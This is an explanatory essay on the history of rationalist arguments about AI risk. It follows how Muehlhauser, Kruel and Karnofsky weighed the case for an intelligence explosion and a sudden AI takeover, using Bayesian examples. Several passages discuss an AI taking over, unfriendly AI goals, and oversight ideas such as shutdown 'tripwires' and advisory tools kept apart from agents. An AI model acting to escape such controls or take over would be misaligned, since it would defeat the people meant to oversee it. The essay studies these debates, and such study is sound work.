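Bayes' theorem shows how much evidence should change people's estimates, but they still need an initial estimate. Take Hanson's estimate of the chance of a sudden takeover by one AI as 1 per cent and Yudkowsky's as 10. If both then see evidence that is ten times more likely if a takeover is coming than if it isn't, Hanson should move to about 9 per cent and Yudkowsky to about 53. Both have updated correctly, but they are further apart in percentage points than before. If the evidence were a thousand times more likely, they would reach about 91 and 99 per cent, and their initial disagreement would hardly matter. Shared standards of reasoning eventually bring people together if strong evidence arrives and they agree on how strong it is. The case of AlphaGo Zero suggests that such agreement is hard to reach, and Yudkowsky worried that strong evidence might not arrive until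 the takeover itself.

Someone could therefore learn everything that Overcoming Bias taught and still side with Hanson. Still, both men believed the question deserved months of argument. The study of rationality doesn't fully explain that belief, because both had been thinking about superhuman machines since the 1990s. The debate also didn't settle the question for their readers. LessWrong opened a few months later with a temporary ban on the subject.

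## Luke Muehlhauser's path from atheism to AI risk

Unlike Hanson and Yudkowsky, the American blogger Luke Muehlhauser came to AI through an interest in human error. He accepted the central argument about a week after first reading it, and less than two years later he was running the Singularity Institute. His path from reasoning to AI risk was not quite the one Yudkowsky had planned for his readers.

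### From an atheist blog to the institute

Muehlhauser described this path in *My Own Story*, the first chapter of *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, an online book he began in 2011. He was once an evangelical Christian. After losing his faith, he started a blog, Common Sense Atheism, where he explained the work of professional philosophers in plain English, and a podcast where he interviewed experts. He still didn't know what he should believe or do instead, and he used the blog to look for answers. He also wanted to know how he could have been so confident of things he had no evidence for. He spent as much time criticising bad reasoning by atheists as by believers.

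This interest led him to LessWrong for its articles on the psychology of rationality, in mid-2010 as far as he could remember. There he first came across Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion. He wrote that it "ran me over like a train" because it was "clearly true". He spent a week looking for counterarguments and then accepted that an intelligence explosion was likely, so long as science kept progressing.

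Muehlhauser put his other projects on hold and spent the next month reading almost everything Yudkowsky had written, along with articles by Bostrom and Omohundro. He began writing for LessWrong and applied to the Singularity Institute's visiting fellows programme. When the institute accepted him, he quit his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley. The institute then hired him, and by the end of 2011 it had made him executive director. He left in 2015 for GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and later oversaw AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy.

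Muehlhauser accepted the argument before his month of reading Yudkowsky, so the Sequences as a whole can't have persuaded him. Yudkowsky had found that most people couldn't follow the case without a lot of groundwork, but Muehlhauser had already done some of it elsewhere. He had concluded that an arbitrary AI would almost certainly not share our values, which was a separate premise of the argument. He based this on the work of the philosopher David Hume, who argued that reason alone can't give anyone a goal, and the psychologist Joshua Greene, who traces many moral judgements to evolved emotions.

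His book presents the material in a different order. Five chapters on reasoning follow his own story, and the chapter "Intelligence Explosion" is the thirteenth of fifteen. He evidently thought other people would need more preparation than he had.

### A change of mind without new evidence

Good's paragraph consists of a definition and a short argument, and reports no observations. Muehlhauser said it affected him because it followed from things he already believed. He hadn't noticed this because people don't automatically update the beliefs that depend on one they have changed. LessWrong's members called such updating "belief propagation."

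They pictured a person's beliefs as a web, in which each belief is linked to the ones that make it more or less likely. Statisticians use a formal version called a Bayesian network, which attaches conditional probabilities to the links. When one probability changes, a computer can work out the effect on all the others. People often change one belief without working out how the change affects the rest.

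Muehlhauser tried not to stop at atheism. He concluded that scientific progress could destroy the world and that no God would step in to prevent it. He came to see moral theory as an urgent engineering problem, and the philosophy of religion no longer seemed important enough to write about. He decided that the best things he could do were to work on reducing AI risk or to earn a lot of money and donate it to people who did.

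The opposite habit is compartmentalization, keeping groups of beliefs apart so that a change in one group never reaches the rest. Will Newsome, another writer on LessWrong, gave the example of statisticians who play the lottery. In a 2010 post, Newsome defined "taking ideas seriously" as updating a belief and then propagating the change accurately and completely through the whole web of beliefs. The best example he could think of was losing a religion, which Muehlhauser had done and Newsome sometimes wished he had. A couple of weeks after they met, Newsome told Muehlhauser that he seemed to have two copies of the gene for taking ideas seriously. Newsome had warned, however, that some ideas were bad for a person's mental health, and he later marked his post as no longer endorsed.

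Bayes' theorem doesn't fully describe how Muehlhauser changed his mind. It describes how to respond to evidence, and an ideal Bayesian reasoner already knows every consequence of its beliefs, so an argument with no new facts could never change its mind. People have to work those consequences out. Good had studied this problem. A chess program's estimate of its chances changes as it searches further ahead, although the pieces haven't moved, and Good called probabilities that change this way "dynamic".

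One reader of Muehlhauser's story compared the paragraph to a big sign pointing at a place where Muehlhauser hadn't been reasoning like a Bayesian. The same reader noticed that Muehlhauser never explained why his earlier beliefs strongly implied an intelligence explosion. This is a serious gap, because the story depends on that claim.

### Three premises and a conclusion

An example with invented numbers shows what belief propagation can and can't do. Suppose someone holds these three opinions:

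- There is a 90 per cent chance that somebody will build a machine as good as people are at designing AI.
- If so, there is an 80 per cent chance that the machine will design a better one.
- If both of those things happen, there is a 60 per cent chance that the improvements will continue until human intelligence is far behind.

If all three are true, there will be an intelligence explosion. Its probability must therefore be at least that of the three together:

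P(explosion) ≥ 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432, or about 43 per cent

It could be higher, because an explosion might also come about in some other way.

Now suppose the same person, asked directly, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 5 per cent. The two answers conflict, and a gambler could profit from that. By their own figures, this person should be willing to pay 43p for a ticket worth £1 if all three premises are true, and to sell for 5p a ticket worth £1 if there is an explosion. They would then lose at least 38p whatever happens. The two trades leave them 38p down, and if the first ticket wins, the second must win too, so they hand over the pound they collect.

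They can remove the conflict by raising the 5 per cent to 43 or more, which is the kind of change Muehlhauser made. They can also keep the 5 per cent and decide that they gave a premise too high a probability. If they keep the first two premises at 90 and 80 per cent, they have to lower the third from 60 per cent to about 7, since 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.07. Or they can adjust both the premises and the conclusion. If they lower the premises to 80, 60 and 40 per cent, they only have to raise the probability of the explosion to 19 per cent.

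Consistency requires changing at least one of the numbers, but it doesn't determine which one. The 60 per cent may be a guess about something the person had never considered until asked. The 5 per cent may be based on a long record of predicted technological revolutions that didn't happen, or only on a feeling that the idea is silly. Hanson knew Good's argument as well as Muehlhauser did, but he thought a sudden takeover was unlikely because he doubted that one machine's improvements would compound so strongly.

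Resolving an inconsistency between beliefs immediately can also be a mistake. The first commenter on Muehlhauser's account of belief propagation wrote that correct beliefs matter more than consistent ones. General relativity and quantum mechanics conflict, but each works very well in its own area, so a physicist who insisted on immediate consistency would have to discard a good theory.

### Alexander Kruel's castle in the air

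Alexander Kruel, a German reader of LessWrong, asked in 2010 why he should believe what the Singularity Institute claimed. He was a donor and could follow much of the reasoning. But each estimate seemed to support another, with little he could check from outside. He called the result a "castle in the air" and complained that nobody had reviewed the work independently. He also wondered why people such as Hanson and Vinge, who knew the arguments, weren't giving everything they had to the institute.

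Another reader argued more precisely that if the case was a chain of reasoning, every link had to be nearly certain for the conclusion to be nearly certain. If it was a web of supporting arguments, it could survive the loss of a few, but then somebody ought to show newcomers which ones mattered. Yudkowsky answered that the positive case was simple and that most of the long arguments rebutted objections. He wrote that most possible artificial minds wouldn't run at human speed and most wouldn't be friendly. He called such claims "antipredictions", meaning that they sound bold only to people whose expectations are too narrow. A critic replied that they were antipredictions only in comparison with science fiction's metal men. The critic had a point, since engineers won't choose among possible minds at random.

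Kruel also asked Muehlhauser what had made him so ready to believe that one paragraph in ordinary English could redirect his whole life, and what evidence could ever persuade him that an intelligence explosion was unlikely. Other readers suggested answers to the second question. The human brain might turn out to be close to the physical limits of computation, or people with computer processors in their brains might prove far cleverer than Newton by practical measures and yet no more useful. These would be real tests, but nobody could have run them in 2010.

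Kruel also sought outside opinions. He drafted a letter to AI researchers, but one LessWrong member thought it would put them off by presenting absurd-sounding claims with no structure. He asked John Baez whether he would read the Sequences and the institute's papers, and Baez replied that he had already read most of them. Kruel concluded that either there was no strong case or a world-class mathematician had failed to understand it. He missed another possibility, that a person can understand an argument and still assign one of its premises a probability of 7 per cent.

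Kruel's request was reasonable, since he admitted he didn't know enough to judge the claims himself, and in 2010 very few specialists had examined them in public. Many have done so since, and careful people still disagree widely. Outside review would have given Kruel a better idea of how uncertain the matter was, but it wouldn't have told him whom to believe.

### The case for leaving ideas unconnected

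Several LessWrong writers doubted that people should propagate their beliefs so thoroughly. Phil Goetz (2009), in *Reason as memetic immune disorder*, argued that compartmentalization can protect people. He recalled missionaries' stories of new converts who read the Bible for the first time and tried to do everything in it, whereas people who grow up with a religion learn which parts they can ignore. Goetz thought every culture carries dangerous ideas along with illogical blind spots that keep them harmless, so someone who learns to reason better may lose the blind spots but keep the ideas.

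Muehlhauser's early life fits this description fairly well. As an evangelical, he believed in theory that Christ would return, but he didn't recall feeling that it would happen soon. He later became an atheist who cared about consistency, and he changed his career after reading a paragraph about the end of human supremacy.

Goetz's evidence was thin, however. Apart from anecdotes, he relied on a 2005 study of 75 Muslim terrorists, more than half of whom, he wrote, had gone to a Western college. He inferred that Western habits of reasoning had made them take their religion literally. But people who attack Western targets can often live and travel in the West, so we would expect many of them to have studied there regardless of how it affected their beliefs. The first commenter explained zealous converts more simply, saying that changing religion as an adult takes unusual zeal in the first place.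 Changing careers because of one paragraph may also take unusual zeal.

*Buckets and memetic immune disorders*, a LessWrong post from 2017, restates Goetz's worry in terms of logic. Reasoning leads people to accept that P implies Q. If they already believe P, they must now believe Q, and if P was a bad idea, the damage spreads. In the invented example, the person who moves from 5 to 43 per cent benefits only to the extent that their three premises are accurate.

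Muehlhauser's readers argued about whether this was a reason to keep beliefs separate. One described a man who believes he will go to heaven when he dies but takes penicillin when he gets pneumonia, so compartmentalization saves his life. Another replied that it also preserves the belief, since the man would soon give up his religion if he judged it by the standards he applies to his car. Connecting beliefs may well lead to better ones eventually, but it can be dangerous while some of the bad ones remain.

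The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander went further in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, which he wrote in 2013 and later reposted. He described a friend who wished that more people had the basic skill of believing an argument once someone had proved it to them. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he thought, "Wait, no, that would be a terrible idea." He expected that he could out-argue an average uneducated person, and that they would be unwise to believe whatever he had just proved. He had been in that person's position himself when he read books of fringe history. Each book seemed obviously right, then the rebuttal did, and then the reply to the rebuttal.

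Alexander's conclusion follows from Bayes' theorem. Suppose a claim starts at 5 per cent and someone presents a convincing argument for it. If false claims of that kind come with convincing arguments as often as true ones do, the argument is no evidence, and the probability should stay at 5 per cent. If convincing arguments are four times as common for true claims, it should rise to about 17 per cent. So a listener has to estimate how well they can tell good arguments from bad ones in that field, and a beginner usually can't tell them apart very well.

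In an earlier version of *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander suggested that taking ideas seriously should be the last skill a person learns, after every skill that helps them judge whether an idea is correct. He had noticed that the people who did it best were also the cleverest he knew. He thought they might need to be, because anyone less clever would already have suffered from too many bad arguments and given up. He praised even these people for ignoring some ideas they couldn't refute, such as Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation.

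Alexander didn't recommend ignoring all arguments, which would leave a person unable to correct false beliefs. He trusted his own reasoning in most cases, but not on notoriously deceptive questions in fields he knew little about. By that rule, Muehlhauser had reason to be cautious, because he was a writer on philosophy and religion who had spent only a week reading about artificial intelligence. He might answer that Good's argument is short and that its steps are about intelligence and design in general, so a philosopher can assess them. This is true of the steps up to the claim that clever machines could design cleverer ones. But how much each improvement helps produce the next is a technical question, and a week is little time to study it.

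Anna Salamon, who worked at the Singularity Institute and later co-founded CFAR, offered a more hopeful answer. *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy* (2010) says that people sometimes refuse to think about a subject because they fear ending up with false beliefs. A believer, for example, might avoid questioning their religion for fear of losing their faith and being damned. Salamon compared explicit reasoning to a friend who is often wrong. Someone who knows the friend's usual mistakes can listen to him safely. She advised people to compare the track records of their own theories, their intuitions and outside experts, and to trust each where it had proved reliable.

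A commenter on Salamon's essay described how he had reasoned his way, very logically, into a multi-level marketing company, a scheme in which sellers earn money by recruiting other sellers. It "only cost me a year of my life and most of my friends." He thought that being able to list one's biases gave no immunity to them. He could check his reasoning against results after a year, but an intelligence explosion has no track record, so Salamon's method leaves people comparing past predictions about other technologies, which is where Hanson and Yudkowsky got stuck.

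### The charge of fanaticism

Muehlhauser himself described how a critic might see his story. The critic would say that he had grown up believing he was on a mission to save humanity before a super-powerful being arrived. After he lost his faith and his sense of purpose, the critic would continue, his "need for an epic purpose" drew him to a new version of the same thing.

He gave several answers in *My Own Story*. One was that the objection is "psychologizing" and doesn't address the evidence about machines. He immediately weakened this answer by conceding that plausible facts about his psychology were some evidence about how readers should respond to him. He was right to concede this, because if he would have embraced the argument whether or not it was sound, his embracing it is little evidence of its soundness. But it isn't evidence against the argument either, and a reader who completely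 discounts his testimony still has to address Good's paragraph.

He also disputed some of the details. He didn't remember feeling that he had to save every last soul, though he admitted being drawn to epic things like the rock band Muse and the film *Avatar*. His memory is the only evidence on this point, and he had learned from the psychology that brought him to LessWrong that people aren't very good at reporting the causes of their own beliefs.

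His last answer was that people who knew his work trusted him. Some readers of Common Sense Atheism had thought the Singularity was a kooky idea but followed him to LessWrong because they respected his willingness to admit mistakes. The institute's staff had made him director so quickly partly because they saw the same quality in him. Their trust is decent evidence that he was sincere but much weaker evidence that he was right, because the staff already agreed with him about AI and the blog's readers were relying on his judgement instead of assessing the question independently. He ended by asking readers to take what he wrote with "a solid serving of salt".

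Wishes can also work in the other direction. One reader of *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* admitted to a strong impulse to flinch away from the subject, feeling that if an intelligence explosion was coming soon, they would have to give up a life they enjoyed and social work they believed in. Salamon later described this kind of problem as several questions sharing one "bucket", so that answering one seems to settle the rest. Her example was a child who won't admit to misspelling "ocean" because she thinks it would mean she can never be a writer. It is easier to be honest about whether an intelligence explosion is likely if the separate question of whether one must change careers is still open. Muehlhauser seems to have answered both within a few weeks.

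### What his story leaves out

Muehlhauser wrote his account more than a year after the events, as the opening of a book meant to persuade. He was then working for the institute whose cause the account supports. He didn't say what counterarguments he found in his week of searching or how he answered them. One reader asked him about both. A list would have let others repeat the search, and would have been better evidence of careful thought than the time he spent.

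He also couldn't know what he would have done if he had read Good's paragraph somewhere else. He found it on LessWrong, where the community admired people for acting on their conclusions and an institute offered fellowships to those who did. A philosopher who read it in a university library in 1965 could have found it equally convincing, but would have had no such institute to apply to.

Muehlhauser wrote that his story surprised people because it was unusual. Readers who found the paragraph interesting and went back to work had no reason to write a chapter about it, so his account can show that the path from rationality to AI risk existed, but not how many people took it.

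## Holden Karnofsky's criticism and change of mind

Holden Karnofsky read the same blogs as Muehlhauser and also relied on Bayes' theorem, but he took about eight years to decide that AI was a serious danger, while Muehlhauser accepted in about a week that an intelligence explosion was likely. In 2007 Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence that they work. That year he also met people who told him about Yudkowsky's ideas. He enjoyed Overcoming Bias and liked its habit of using the theorem to discuss why people believed things. He accepted early on that very powerful AI was possible and wouldn't necessarily share human values. But he didn't think this was a reason to give money to the Singularity Institute, and in 2012 he published a long criticism of it.

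### GiveWell's talks with the institute

In *Singularity Summit* (2010), a GiveWell blog post, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and he regretted that so many people laughed off the subject. He still didn't think the institute was a good place for donors' money. Paul Crowley, a reader, asked whether even the best ordinary charity could compete with one that slightly reduced the risk of human extinction. Karnofsky agreed with the point "if taken literally", but thought it fell far short of a reason to support any actual charity. He was bothered that the arguments he heard would have sounded equally good whatever the facts about the world or the people asking for money.

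Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, replied with an example about voting. In some American swing states, one vote has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, but voting can still be reasonable. Suppose one person's efforts had the same chance of reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On average, they would reduce the risk by one in a billion, which is worth about seven lives even counting only people already alive.

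Karnofsky was willing to act on small probabilities that he could trust. He said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he were confident in the figures. He had no such confidence in estimates of the institute's chance of success, and compared giving to it with Pascal's Mugging, Yudkowsky's name for a puzzle in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic to harm an unimaginable number of people.

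In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's visiting fellows programme, and a few others. Karnofsky's notes show how much of the institute's work concerned rationality. Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two books for the general public. Murray was planning a summer "Rationality Bootcamp". Michael Vassar, the institute's president, wanted to assemble experts to make sense of confusing research on subjects such as nutrition, both to help the public and to demonstrate that "skill at making sense of the world" existed.

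Karnofsky said that people with rare insight and "general rationality" ought to be able to turn them into something outsiders would recognise, such as patents, publications or successful products. Murray and his colleagues called this a fair view for an outsider and said they were working to prove themselves, but they worried that publishing useful work on AI might help somebody build an unfriendly AI first. Karnofsky suggested harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation. Translation looks less harmless now, because researchers first presented the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, as a way to translate text.

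The institute was then spending about $500,000 a year, and its representatives told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more money. A staff member later complained that Murray was the wrong person to ask about this, although Vassar had arranged the meeting and corrected the notes. Both sides agreed that an infinitesimal chance of success was not enough reason to donate.

### Why a huge estimate can count for very little

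Karnofsky put his objection into mathematical form in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He criticised people who multiplied several rough guesses together and supported whichever charity came out highest.

He explained the problem with a website that rates beers. BeerAdvocate starts each beer with ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, then 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews, which aren't much evidence that it is exceptional, therefore scores only 3.97, while one with a hundred scores 4.88.

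A charity has no comparable number of reviews, so Karnofsky used two bell curves. One represents a person's prior beliefs about how much good an action is likely to do. Its mean is 0, the value of an average action, and its variance, a measure of spread, is *A*. The other represents the likely error in an estimate, *X*, of how much good this particular action would do, and has variance *B*. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. Bayes' theorem gives an average of 0 and *X* in which the more precise figure gets more weight:

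Adjusted value = (0/*A* + *X*/*B*) / (1/*A* + 1/*B*) = *X* × *A*/(*A* + *B*)

Suppose *A* is 1 and somebody estimates that an action is worth 10. If the estimate is as precise as the prior, so that *B* is also 1, the adjusted value is 5. If the estimate is much less precise, so that *B* is 100, the adjusted value is 10/101, or about 0.1.

This matters for appeals to enormous stakes, where a donor might argue that even if an estimate is 99.99 per cent likely to be completely wrong, the remaining 0.01 per cent is worth a great deal when *X* is large enough. Karnofsky answered that with so little evidence, the possible error grows with the claim. If the error's standard deviation, the square root of *B*, equals the estimate itself, then *B* equals *X*² and the adjusted value is *X*/(1 + *X*²). A claim of 10 then has an adjusted value of about 0.1, and a claim of a million has one of about a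 millionth. Once the claim is greater than 1, increasing it without better evidence lowers its adjusted value.

The best reply to this argument concerns the shape of the prior. Toby Ord, the philosopher who founded Giving What We Can, agreed that people should adjust their estimates but denied that a bell curve was right for cases like the mugger's. With a bell curve of variance 1, the chance that an action is worth 10 or more is about one in 10²³. This practically rules out exceptional actions before anyone looks at the evidence, yet some have happened, such as the eradication of smallpox. Suppose instead that 1 per cent of actions belong to a much more variable group, with a standard deviation of 100. If an action is claimed to be worth 100, and the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of 100, its expected value is then about 0.46. That is still far below 100, but it is 46 times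 the 0.01 that Karnofsky's assumptions give.

Karnofsky didn't claim to know the right prior, and said he trusted his intuitions more than the formula. Few people would let a child drown to avoid ruining a $1,000 suit because of a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research could save two lives. In the comments, Amodei took the main point to be the practical one that explicit calculations of expected value are often too hard to do well, even if maximising it is the right goal.

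When GiveWell cross-posted the essay to LessWrong, Yudkowsky objected to its charts. In the example with *A* and *B* both equal to 1, the prior almost rules out values near 10, and the estimate almost rules out values near 0. The formula gives 5, which is extremely unlikely under either one. Yudkowsky thought someone in this position should notice their confusion and look for the mistake. Other readers defended the charts as artificial illustrations of how the adjustment works.

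Yudkowsky agreed with Karnofsky that arguments shouldn't rely on tiny probabilities. He wrote that he had told colleagues "over and over" to stop using them, and that anyone who couldn't argue for at least a medium probability of a large impact shouldn't bother. He argued that AI would very probably have an enormous impact and that people could do something about it. Karnofsky's formula is therefore a good answer to the many donors Karnofsky had met who thought any chance at all was enough. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky unless one also shows that his estimates were unreliable.

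### The critique of May 2012

Karnofsky set out his criticism of the institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, which he posted on LessWrong in May 2012. Amodei and Beckstead read a draft, as did Alexander Kruel, who had been asking for an outside review since 2010. Karnofsky thought the institute's work would most likely have no effect. If it had any, he expected it to increase the risk of human extinction.

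He reached this conclusion partly because he was more pessimistic than the institute about its own plan. He imagined that its researchers had built an extremely powerful AI, written what they believed was an airtight argument that its goals were friendly, and had a hundred of the world's best-qualified people check it. Even then, he put the chance of disaster when they switched it on at more than 90 per cent. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, who had pointed out that after decades of practice cryptographers still made mistakes in their security proofs or in the definitions of security they used. Karnofsky thought complicated plans usually failed when nobody could test them and learn from the results.

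Karnofsky proposed building tools instead of agents. Google Maps is a tool because it compares possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive the route. Karnofsky thought programmers could usually separate the calculation from the action, so they could build a very intelligent machine that only gave advice. They could then use it to study safety and test their ideas before letting any machine act by itself. He criticized the institute for seeming to assume that advanced AI would be an agent and for publishing almost nothing about why.

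He also doubted that AI would jump suddenly from specialised programs to general intelligence. If it developed gradually, he thought, people would face the problem with far better tools, and theories from 2012 would be useless. He had discussed this the year before with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and donor to the institute, in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn hoped researchers would develop safety devices such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly. Karnofsky compared some of the institute's work to trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use.

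The rest of the critique was about the institute itself, including its claim to unusual rationality. Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little. But he thought they didn't prove that their author was rational, just as good essays about basketball wouldn't prove that their author could play. He agreed with Yudkowsky that the rationalist should be whoever is "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility". Karnofsky looked for evidence of such achievement, in the form of successful businesses, major awards, clear innovations or wealth, and didn't find much. He also noted that the institute had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget for the year was $541,080.

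Success is a reasonable test of instrumental rationality but a poor test of epistemic rationality. A person can weigh evidence well and have no talent for business, and many rich people hold unreasonable beliefs. But the institute was about to spin off a group, which became CFAR, to teach rationality, so it was fair to ask for evidence that its methods worked.

Karnofsky thought that unearned confidence in one's own rationality could do damage. He thought that when outsiders rejected the institute's arguments, it too often decided that the outsiders reasoned badly instead of trying to improve the arguments. He also noticed that its staff seemed to spend more time on LessWrong posts and rationality training than on the theory of Friendly AI. The staff might reply that making people more rational would eventually win support for the cause. He argued that this defense would make it even more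 important to find out whether their views on AI came from superior rationality, and he saw nobody testing this.

### What the institute conceded

Muehlhauser read a draft of the critique soon after he became executive director. He replied that Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but not clearly answered in anything published. He put the objection about tools in the second group.

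In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the institute's leaders openly disagreed about what had held it back. When Muehlhauser listed recent reforms, Yudkowsky added that they had needed more money. Muehlhauser replied that a donor database, a strategic plan and basic checks on spending were all "literally from the Nonprofits for Dummies book". When he had phoned the institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He thought the main obstacle had often been "a gap in general rationality", not a shortage of funds. Yudkowsky then explained that he had known he couldn't run the organisation, and had hoped others would while he worked on AI and wrote the Sequences.

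A reader who had watched Wikimedia and other charities grow found this quite normal, because small groups of enthusiasts often take years to learn such things. Another worried that if the staff had ignored standard advice on running a charity, they might also have missed something basic when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers.

Muehlhauser, the head of the institute, also asked whether its staff were rational in general or just good at philosophy, and whether they were any more rational than someone who had kept a small business going for five years. The answer affected how much he should trust their opinions. He later added that a conversation with Yudkowsky had raised his opinion of Yudkowsky's rationality, since some apparent mistakes now looked harder to foresee, but he had still publicly questioned the rationality that was supposed to make the institute's judgement about AI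 trustworthy.

Yudkowsky conceded much less about tools. He allowed that they might be somewhat safer than agents, but argued that calling a program a tool didn't make its mathematics much easier to get right. Other readers raised more practical objections. One said that people might follow a brilliant plan from an advisory machine without understanding what the plan would do. Another, a systems administrator, said he wrote programs that answered questions and then, once they were reliable, let them act with as little supervision as possible. AI companies have since done much the same, first selling chatbots that answer questions and later letting them run programs and carry out long tasks.

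Karnofsky had anticipated part of this. He expected that some people might rush to build agents to gain power, but he thought anyone that reckless would also ignore a theory of Friendly AI. In that case, he thought the solution would be better security rather than more of the institute's theory. He offered to read up to 50,000 words of official replies. By September, both Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had posted longer replies.

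### Why he changed his mind

Four years later, in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that he had changed his position. By then he was running the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell. It had begun to fund work on AI risk, and he considered the subject an outstanding opportunity for donors. He explained his reasons at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

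The most important reason for Karnofsky's change of mind was what he learned about outside experts. In 2012 he assumed that any subject so important would have real experts, who probably had strong arguments against the institute but weren't bothering to state them. His best guess was that these arguments concerned tools and agents. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and got to know more people who worked on AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues had little interest in the risks or were afraid of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have any concrete reason to dismiss the risks.

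Before Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Karnofsky skimmed it and thought its message was much like the institute's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or tear it apart. Instead it attracted a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in early 2015 persuaded him that the strong hidden objections he had imagined didn't exist. He concluded that there was no established field of experts on the question.

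Suppose, using invented numbers, that Karnofsky had begun with a 50 per cent chance that a decisive objection existed, and thought experts were four times as likely to be silent if one existed as if none did. Their silence should have raised his estimate to 80 per cent. Once he learned that they would probably have been silent either way, because they had never studied the question, his estimate should have returned to 50 per cent. He would then have had one less reason to doubt the institute, but no new evidence that it was right.

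Some of the positive evidence came from progress in AI. Karnofsky became more familiar with deep learning, which trains large networks on data, and with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get rewards. Reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Both methods made it very hard to see how a program reached its decisions, whereas his proposal had relied on a machine that could display its reasoning. He had always known that AI might develop this way but had thought it unlikely. During 2015 he also changed his mind about how soon AI might transform society.

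Karnofsky came to think better of arguments that are simple and logical but lead to strange conclusions. New arguments about AI had surprisingly little to do with his change of mind. He had understood the basic case since 2007, and he didn't recall discovering any fallacy in his old position. When he had tried such strange arguments on friends, they usually said that the ideas "seem crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly", and he had taken this as a bad sign. He later read about Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who used simple reasoning to reach conclusions that shocked people, such as that homosexual acts should be legal, and was surprised by how often Bentham had been right. He also studied the history of philanthropy and found more successful long-term projects than he had expected, many of them with little chance to test and adjust along the way.

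The influence of the people Karnofsky met is harder to separate from his other reasons for changing his mind. He got to know more people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and found that they had thought about AI much more carefully than he had supposed. Carl Shulman, who had worked at the Singularity Institute, particularly impressed him. Key researchers didn't rely on tiny probabilities and generally expected to show that the important scenarios had a chance of at least 1 or 10 per cent. Beckstead, who had debated voting with him in 2010, had become his housemate and colleague. Karnofsky considered his changing social circle a relatively minor influence. But much of what he knew about AI researchers' opinions came from friends in the field, so these friendships also affected the evidence he counted under other headings.

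Karnofsky had worried about this kind of influence for years. Early on, he suspected that he and the community both gave too much weight to arguments in a style they enjoyed, and he tried to become more like successful people who didn't talk that way. By 2016 he had decided that such people were often too busy to think about AI risk, and that years of careful thought mattered more than achievements in another field. He had therefore given up part of his 2012 objection about rationality. Someone who still accepted that objection could reply that thinking about a question for a long time, among people who agree, doesn't reliably produce the right answer.

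### What he kept

Karnofsky kept several of his earlier views. He still rejected the argument that an infinitesimal chance of saving the future outweighs all other good causes, and he still thought it reasonable for people with little time to give to GiveWell's recommended charities. He still believed that much of the effective altruism community put too little weight on testing ideas against results, and that it was unwise to bet on an argument just because nobody could find a flaw in it. He still saw some potential in tools, although he now saw a greater risk that they would prove impractical. He credited MIRI, as the institute was by then called, with better management, but he didn't say that its staff were unusually rational. He also didn't take back his warning that an AI with supposedly friendly goals would probably turn out badly.

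Karnofsky also thought that people who held his old opinions were not necessarily unreasonable, and that his new ones might be just as flawed. This is a much weaker endorsement than Muehlhauser's "clearly true", although both men later devoted much of their careers to the problem. According to Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now known, Karnofsky left the organisation in April 2024. He joined Anthropic, Amodei's company, in 2025.

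## Two attempts to teach rationality apart from AI

Karnofsky complained in 2012 that the Singularity Institute's staff seemed to spend more time on rationality than on the theory of Friendly AI. People at the institute also tried twice to teach rationality separately from AI. LessWrong opened in 2009 with a ban on discussing AI, which lasted about two months. CFAR began in 2012 by offering to teach reasoning to people whatever their goals, but in 2016 it announced that it would concentrate on AI safety.

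People who learn to reason well may end up worried about AI whatever they set out to study. But the teachers were already worried about AI when they began, which could have produced the same result.

### The ban on two topics

When LessWrong opened, Yudkowsky barred discussion of the Singularity and artificial general intelligence (a machine that can think about any subject as people can) until the end of April 2009. According to the site's About page, the ban was "to prevent topic drift while this community blog is being established". Readers began to call the subjects "The Topics that Must Not be Named". According to LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named*, they sometimes called the Singularity Institute "The Institute that Must Not be Named".

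Yudkowsky had explained the plan on Overcoming Bias in February. He admitted that he had been writing too much about the Singularity, because he was finally saying what he had wanted to say for years, and he apologised to readers who were not interested. He also feared that a site meant for a general audience would narrow and disappear.

His main reason was that the idea of Friendly AI seemed to make people less enthusiastic about everything else. He gave the example of a lawyer who spends an hour in a soup kitchen. The lawyer could feed more people by working that hour and donating the pay, but the visit keeps them involved, and they may give more later. Outsiders can't easily help with AI research in this way, but they can help spread rationality by handing out flyers, running events or getting lessons on bias into schools.

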